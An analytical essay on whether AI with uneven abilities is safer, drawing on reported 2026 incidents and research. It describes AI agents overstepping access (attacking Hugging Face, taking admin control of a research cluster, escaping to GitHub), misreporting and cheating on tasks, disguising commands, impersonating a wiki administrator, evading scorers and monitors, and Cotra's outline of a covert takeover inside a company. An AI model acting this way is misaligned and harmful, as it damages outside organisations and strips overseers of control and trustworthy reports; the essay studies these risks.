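Shah and colleagues would defend against misuse mainly by controlling access to dangerous abilities. Developers would first test whether a model can cause serious harm, and add safeguards if it can. If the developers can't get past the safeguards, outsiders may not be able to either, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker may try much harder than the developers did. They would prefer to remove the dangerous ability, but in 2025 they considered this technically infeasible.

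### A lasting seizure of control

A lasting takeover would require the most judgment from an AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. It would need to predict what people will notice, decide when to hide and when to act, and adapt when they respond. Sienicki and Sienicki call this ability strategic competence and distinguish it from technical skill. They consider it unnecessary for some disasters but important for any attempt to keep influence against opposition.

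OpenAI's agents showed that some of the supposed requirements are unnecessary. OpenAI gave them no common plan and they showed little sign of scheming, but they still organized an attack that continued after individual agents had stopped. They also gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters.

Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents depends on the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an announcement from the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. By that standard, OpenAI arguably lost control for more than a week in July, since it could not stop an attack it didn't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a stricter standard, under which regaining control must be extremely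 costly or impossible. The incident did not meet that standard, because OpenAI ended the runs and locked the main model away once it understood what was happening.

The UN panel found that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. Its source is the international report, which came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to that report, the relevant behavior had appeared only in basic forms and mostly in laboratory settings, which is no longer a fair description. Current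 abilities may still be insufficient, because nobody has shown an AI holding on to power after people discover it.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and then draw in newer and more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of the development of future models, and eventually exploit governments' and armed forces' dependence on those models. In late August, Cotra expected leading agents to be able to start such an operation within about six months, though she did not predict that a takeover would be complete by then.

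Cotra's forecast depends on whether agents could deceive people as readily as they tried to deceive an automatic scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts she and the other investigators studied, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. These trials were small and fairly obvious, but Cotra thinks the agents could easily have worked on fooling human investigators if they had focused on that. Several of their techniques would have altered the same records that people read.

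The agents' failure to get past the scorer is evidence against her view. Hundreds of agents worked for days without discovering that the check they feared did not exist, because they had no safe way to test for it. An AI hiding from people would have the same problem for months. It can't easily test whether a security team is suspicious without giving the team something to find, so retries would help little.

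Noticing an attempt doesn't always end it, though. One of OpenAI's teams saw unauthorized messages in late May, and an outage in early July led to a security response. The leaders of that response did not realize how significant the messages were, and the company then restarted its hacking tests, which gave the agents another chance. If defenders keep misunderstanding the warnings, an AI with poor judgment about people could get several chances to hide.

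People could also give up control without any AI seizing it. The Singapore document mentions that somebody might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because the AI seems more capable or efficient, until people can no longer take them back. This would require no strategy from the AI. Excellent results on checkable tasks could persuade people to trust a lopsided AI with decisions it makes badly. But handing over decisions is not permanent in itself, and none of the nine cases shows people losing the ability to reverse it. The owner of DataTalks.Club, for example, stopped letting agents run Terraform.

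## Whether a lopsided AI is safer than an evenly capable one

Whether a lopsided AI is safer depends on which evenly capable AI it is compared with. Suppose the lopsided AI is far better than any person at breaking into computers but as careless as a beginner in judging which ones it should break into. An AI that was a beginner at both would be safer, because it couldn't get into most of the computers it wrongly chose as targets. Most of the disagreement is about an AI far better than people at both, which would make fewer mistakes but could carry out a much more ambitious plan if it had one.

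### Poor strategy as protection

The main argument that a lopsided AI is safer comes from Morris and colleagues. Such an AI may be too specialized to carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it needs people to fill the gaps, and those people can watch what it does. They think this arguably makes a loss of control less likely than with an evenly capable AI. They also suggest treating improvement in an AI's weakest abilities as a warning, because tasks such as planning a biological attack take both reasoning and specialist knowledge. They offer no data on either point and call for research. The protection also depends on the people who fill the gaps meaning well, and some don't, such as the hackers who directed Claude in 2025.

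An AI with poor strategic judgment should also be easier to catch. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. METR's tester inside Anthropic found monitors that were trivial to get around. But the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

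Some AIs have revealed their own escapes. The unreleased OpenAI model that posted to GitHub in July was submitting an entry to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, observes that most of the models that escaped did so to report that they had finished a task, which is how people found out. He adds that a model that escaped for another reason might have gone unnoticed. The known cases may therefore understate how well AIs can hide.

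### Greenblatt's view before and after July

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that AI models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. On some kinds of task, the models cheated well over half the time. This behavior was worst where a program could not easily check the result.

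One of Greenblatt's remedies was to let the model stop only after it wrote that it had completed the whole task. It sometimes wrote this falsely, but when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. An AI planning to deceive him would hardly have admitted this so readily. Greenblatt suspected that a mix of habits rewarded in training together made the AI try to look successful. He did not think the behavior reflected "coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage".

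He still expected catastrophe if nobody solved the problem. He gave a 70% chance that these particular faults would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

Since the July incidents, Greenblatt has become more worried about how often and how badly AIs misbehave, but he has not concluded that current models scheme. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, he said he had expected misbehavior to become rarer but more extreme, and that this had roughly happened, apart from a recent "spike in behavior that I did not expect". He cited GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved more than GPT-5.5 in several ways, and the British tests in which agents acted against real people. In his scenario, the AIs that begin to automate AI research are sloppy but not malicious, and scheming probably appears once their successors are far above human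 level. He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% to 40%.

His description partly supports the argument that a lopsided AI is safer, because the models he used were bad at hiding their failures. But it also weakens that argument, because OpenAI's agents did not need to scheme or have good judgment to attack a company.

### Why threats and bargains may not work

Morris and colleagues call the opposite danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. An AI with superhuman ability in a narrow field might lack the common sense to use that ability safely, and might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

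A competent adversary often holds back because it anticipates the consequences. Stuxnet's makers limited the damage at Natanz partly to avoid discovery, and Russian-speaking hackers often leave Russian organizations alone to avoid the police. OpenAI's agents put a company's private data at risk for a test result worth almost nothing. An adversary with good judgment would probably have saved such an attack for a more valuable target.

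A threat deters an AI only if the AI foresees the penalty, believes that it applies and cares about it. Claude Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, so a penalty for harming real people might have seemed irrelevant. OpenAI's agents did fear disqualification by the scorer, but responded by looking for ways to evade it. An agent whose run will end within days may also have little to lose.

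Bargaining with an AI is more likely to work if it wants something easy to provide. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked why an AI that wanted a high score wouldn't just break into its developer's servers, award itself the score and stop. Greenblatt replied that developers would then strengthen those servers and train AIs not to attack them. AIs trained this way might have broader aims or plan further ahead, which would make them harder to satisfy.

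Despite these arguments, an evenly superhuman AI could still be hard to restrain. It would understand a threat, but might also know that people couldn't carry the threat out. Deterrence makes the evenly capable AI safer only while people still have power over it.

### Trust earned on the wrong tasks

Morris and colleagues warn that users may judge an AI's weakest abilities by its strongest ones, which could lead them to give a lopsided AI too much responsibility. Suppose a manager sees an AI get 99 out of 100 checkable tasks right and expects the same of its decisions. If it gets only 60 out of 100 decisions right, it will make 40 mistakes where the manager expected one.

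Those mistakes can be hard to see. Greenblatt asked an AI to write a set of questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw immediately. Having a second AI review the work helps, according to Redwood Research, but the reviewer can also be misled by the write-up, sometimes even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

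Misplaced trust would matter most in AI research. Greenblatt expects companies to hand over much of their safety research to AI, including conceptually confusing questions that have no quick test. Making a model more capable involves many checkable tasks, so a lopsided AI would speed up that work more than safety research. Greenblatt calls one possible result "Slopolis", a world in which highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good and is hard to grade.

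An early warning is also less valuable if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. Suppose a more dangerous system would normally arrive two years after the warning. If AI makes capability research four times as fast, the system arrives in six months. If the same AI makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, safety researchers get nine months' worth of work done before then, instead of 24.

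An evenly capable AI could do safety research well, but people would still have to know that it was trying to. Greenblatt hopes that a sufficiently careful and well-meaning AI could make its successors even safer. A lopsided AI might be unable to do this even if it meant just as well.

### Six runs in 141,006

Even a small failure rate produces many incidents if people use AI enough. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, six break-ins in 141,006 runs or about one in 23,500, a million runs would produce

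1,000,000 × 6 / 141,006 ≈ 43

break-ins. If developers halved the rate while people ran ten times as many tasks, the number of break-ins would still rise fivefold.

The rate of 43 per million is not a forecast for AI agents in general. If the six runs had been independent, the plausible range from chance alone would be about 16 to 93 per million, but four of them shared one scenario. Counting the three affected organizations instead of the six runs gives about 21 per million, with a plausible range of 4 to 62. Those four cases might not have occurred if the fictional target in their shared scenario had been given a different name.

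All six also depended on the faulty internet connection. If the connection was closed in some runs, the rate among the open ones was higher than one in 23,500. For example, if only one run in 100 had been open, the rate among those would have been one in 235.

The British tests show how much the set-up matters. With internet access deliberately switched on, 10 of 122 runs included unauthorized actions against outsiders. That is about 82,000 per million, or roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. The two counts cover different behavior, since many of the British cases were not break-ins, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

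To calculate a useful failure rate, researchers would need to count ordinary tasks instead of hacking tests, and sort them by what the agent could access and what it had permission to do. They would also need to look for failures, since victims don't always notice them.

### Likelihood, size and foresight

Arguments about whether a lopsided AI is safer often fail to distinguish between how likely harm is, how large it could be, and how well people can foresee it, even though an AI can be safer in one of these respects and more dangerous in another.

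Suppose one AI causes about 40 accidents a year that cost $1 million each. Another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $40 billion of damage. Both cost $40 million a year on average. The owner of the first AI can expect about 28 to 52 accidents in most years and can set money aside for them. The second AI has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without any damage, so a clean record over that time would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

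People who think a lopsided AI is safer tend to expect it to fail often and visibly but to be incapable of the long deception that a takeover would require. They may be right about a takeover, but their argument is less convincing for the largest possible accident, because a self-spreading program needs little judgment once it is running. A lopsided AI might cause many small accidents and, rarely, a huge one, and people could not tell from a long record of small accidents how large the worst could be.

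After the incidents of 2026, developers can predict that some agents will misjudge what is in scope, but they can't easily predict which agent will find a forgotten access token or which fictional company will share a name with a real one. Repeated tests can uncover mistakes that vary at random between attempts, but a mistake with a rare trigger stays hidden until a test happens to include that trigger. Morris and colleagues add that forecasters who track only AI's general level could miss a jump in one skill. If AI suddenly became much better at finding software flaws, for instance, attackers could threaten power grids or banks before defenders had caught up.

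### What better judgment would change

Better judgment should reduce accidents, but it could also help an AI that misbehaves deliberately. A simple model shows when each effect matters more. Let j stand for the quality of an AI's judgment, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The expected harm is then

A × (1 − j) + m × D × j⁵

where A is the harm from accidents when the AI has no judgment, m is the chance that the AI has a harmful aim of its own, and D is the harm if it achieves that aim. The j⁵ assumes a plan with five steps that need judgment. With A at 10 and D at 1,000, in arbitrary units, the results are:

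| Quality of judgment | Expected harm if m is 0.1% | Expected harm if m is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

If an AI is very unlikely to have a harmful aim, expected harm keeps falling as its judgment improves, right up to perfect judgment. If the chance of a harmful aim, m, is 10%, a small improvement in judgment reduces expected harm, but a large one greatly increases it. With these numbers, perfect judgment is safer than none only if m is below 1%.

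Nobody knows the real value of m. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno writes that studies have not shown released models to have lasting goals incompatible with human safety or control. But in staged tests, models have concealed their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. Neither finding gives a probability for a future model with much better judgment.

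The value of m could also rise or fall as judgment improves. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that punishing bad behavior generally teaches children decent values, and that developers can test and correct an AI far more thoroughly than parents can a child. Greenblatt agreed that such training works to some extent, but worried that developers would keep rewarding the cheating they failed to notice, so the AI might learn to cheat only when people couldn't find out. An AI with poor judgment would often guess wrong about when that was, but one with good judgment would seldom be caught, so training would correct less of its cheating.

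It might help to improve some parts of an AI's judgment before others. An agent that asks who owns a system before deleting anything would cause fewer accidents, and that habit would be of little use in a takeover. Being able to predict when a security team will become suspicious would help a hostile AI much more. But the two abilities overlap, because an agent that understands what people would object to also knows what it would need to hide. OpenAI's agents understood that their attack was unauthorized and went ahead anyway, so developers need evidence that an AI will act on its understanding before they can count better judgment as a gain in safety.

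### Whether people heed the warnings

A clumsy AI gives people more chances to notice a problem. If people respond effectively to each warning 20% of the time, they have an 89% chance of responding effectively to at least one of ten independent warnings, but only a 20% chance if a careful AI slips up just once. But warnings inside one company are not independent. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the signs it saw in May, June and early July.

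Outside warnings also had a limited effect. OpenAI took part in METR's spring study of rogue deployments but did not use its AI monitors on the hacking tests in July.

Developers responded much more strongly after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic checked its own tests, and OpenAI paused some of its training, accepting a delay to its own products for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that the pause for OpenAI's next model, Astra, lasted two weeks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Heath that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

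The delay to Astra was short, however. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, but according to Mowshowitz's *AI #181* it was still on track for wide release in August, and it has since come out. Neither the attack nor the rating was enough to keep the model off the market, though OpenAI may still have heeded the warning, since safeguards can reduce the risk of a dangerous model.

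Companies have also been slow to share some warnings that other developers could learn from. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In late May they began posing as one of its administrators, using a username that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The incident became public only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months.

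Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress to deal with advanced models that escape their safeguards, though introducing a bill doesn't oblige any company to do anything. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Lieu as citing the Hugging Face attack.

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how society would respond to worse incidents. Patel hopes that if an AI killed 1,000 people to raise a company's profits, society would insist on a solution before going further. Greenblatt thinks competing governments might accept incidents that were becoming rarer, even if each was more severe. Companies might also train away the visible symptoms and believe they had fixed the cause. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that outsiders currently have too little information about training to tell whether a company has fixed the cause or only the symptoms.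 He thinks ordinary, careful work might well be enough to solve the problem, but that it would be expensive and slow companies down.

Warnings may also become harder to understand. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt wrote that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents seemed to be growing faster than the help better AIs could give. It helped him and his colleagues that the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people. They also had no strong reason to suspect that the AI reading the transcripts would sabotage their work.
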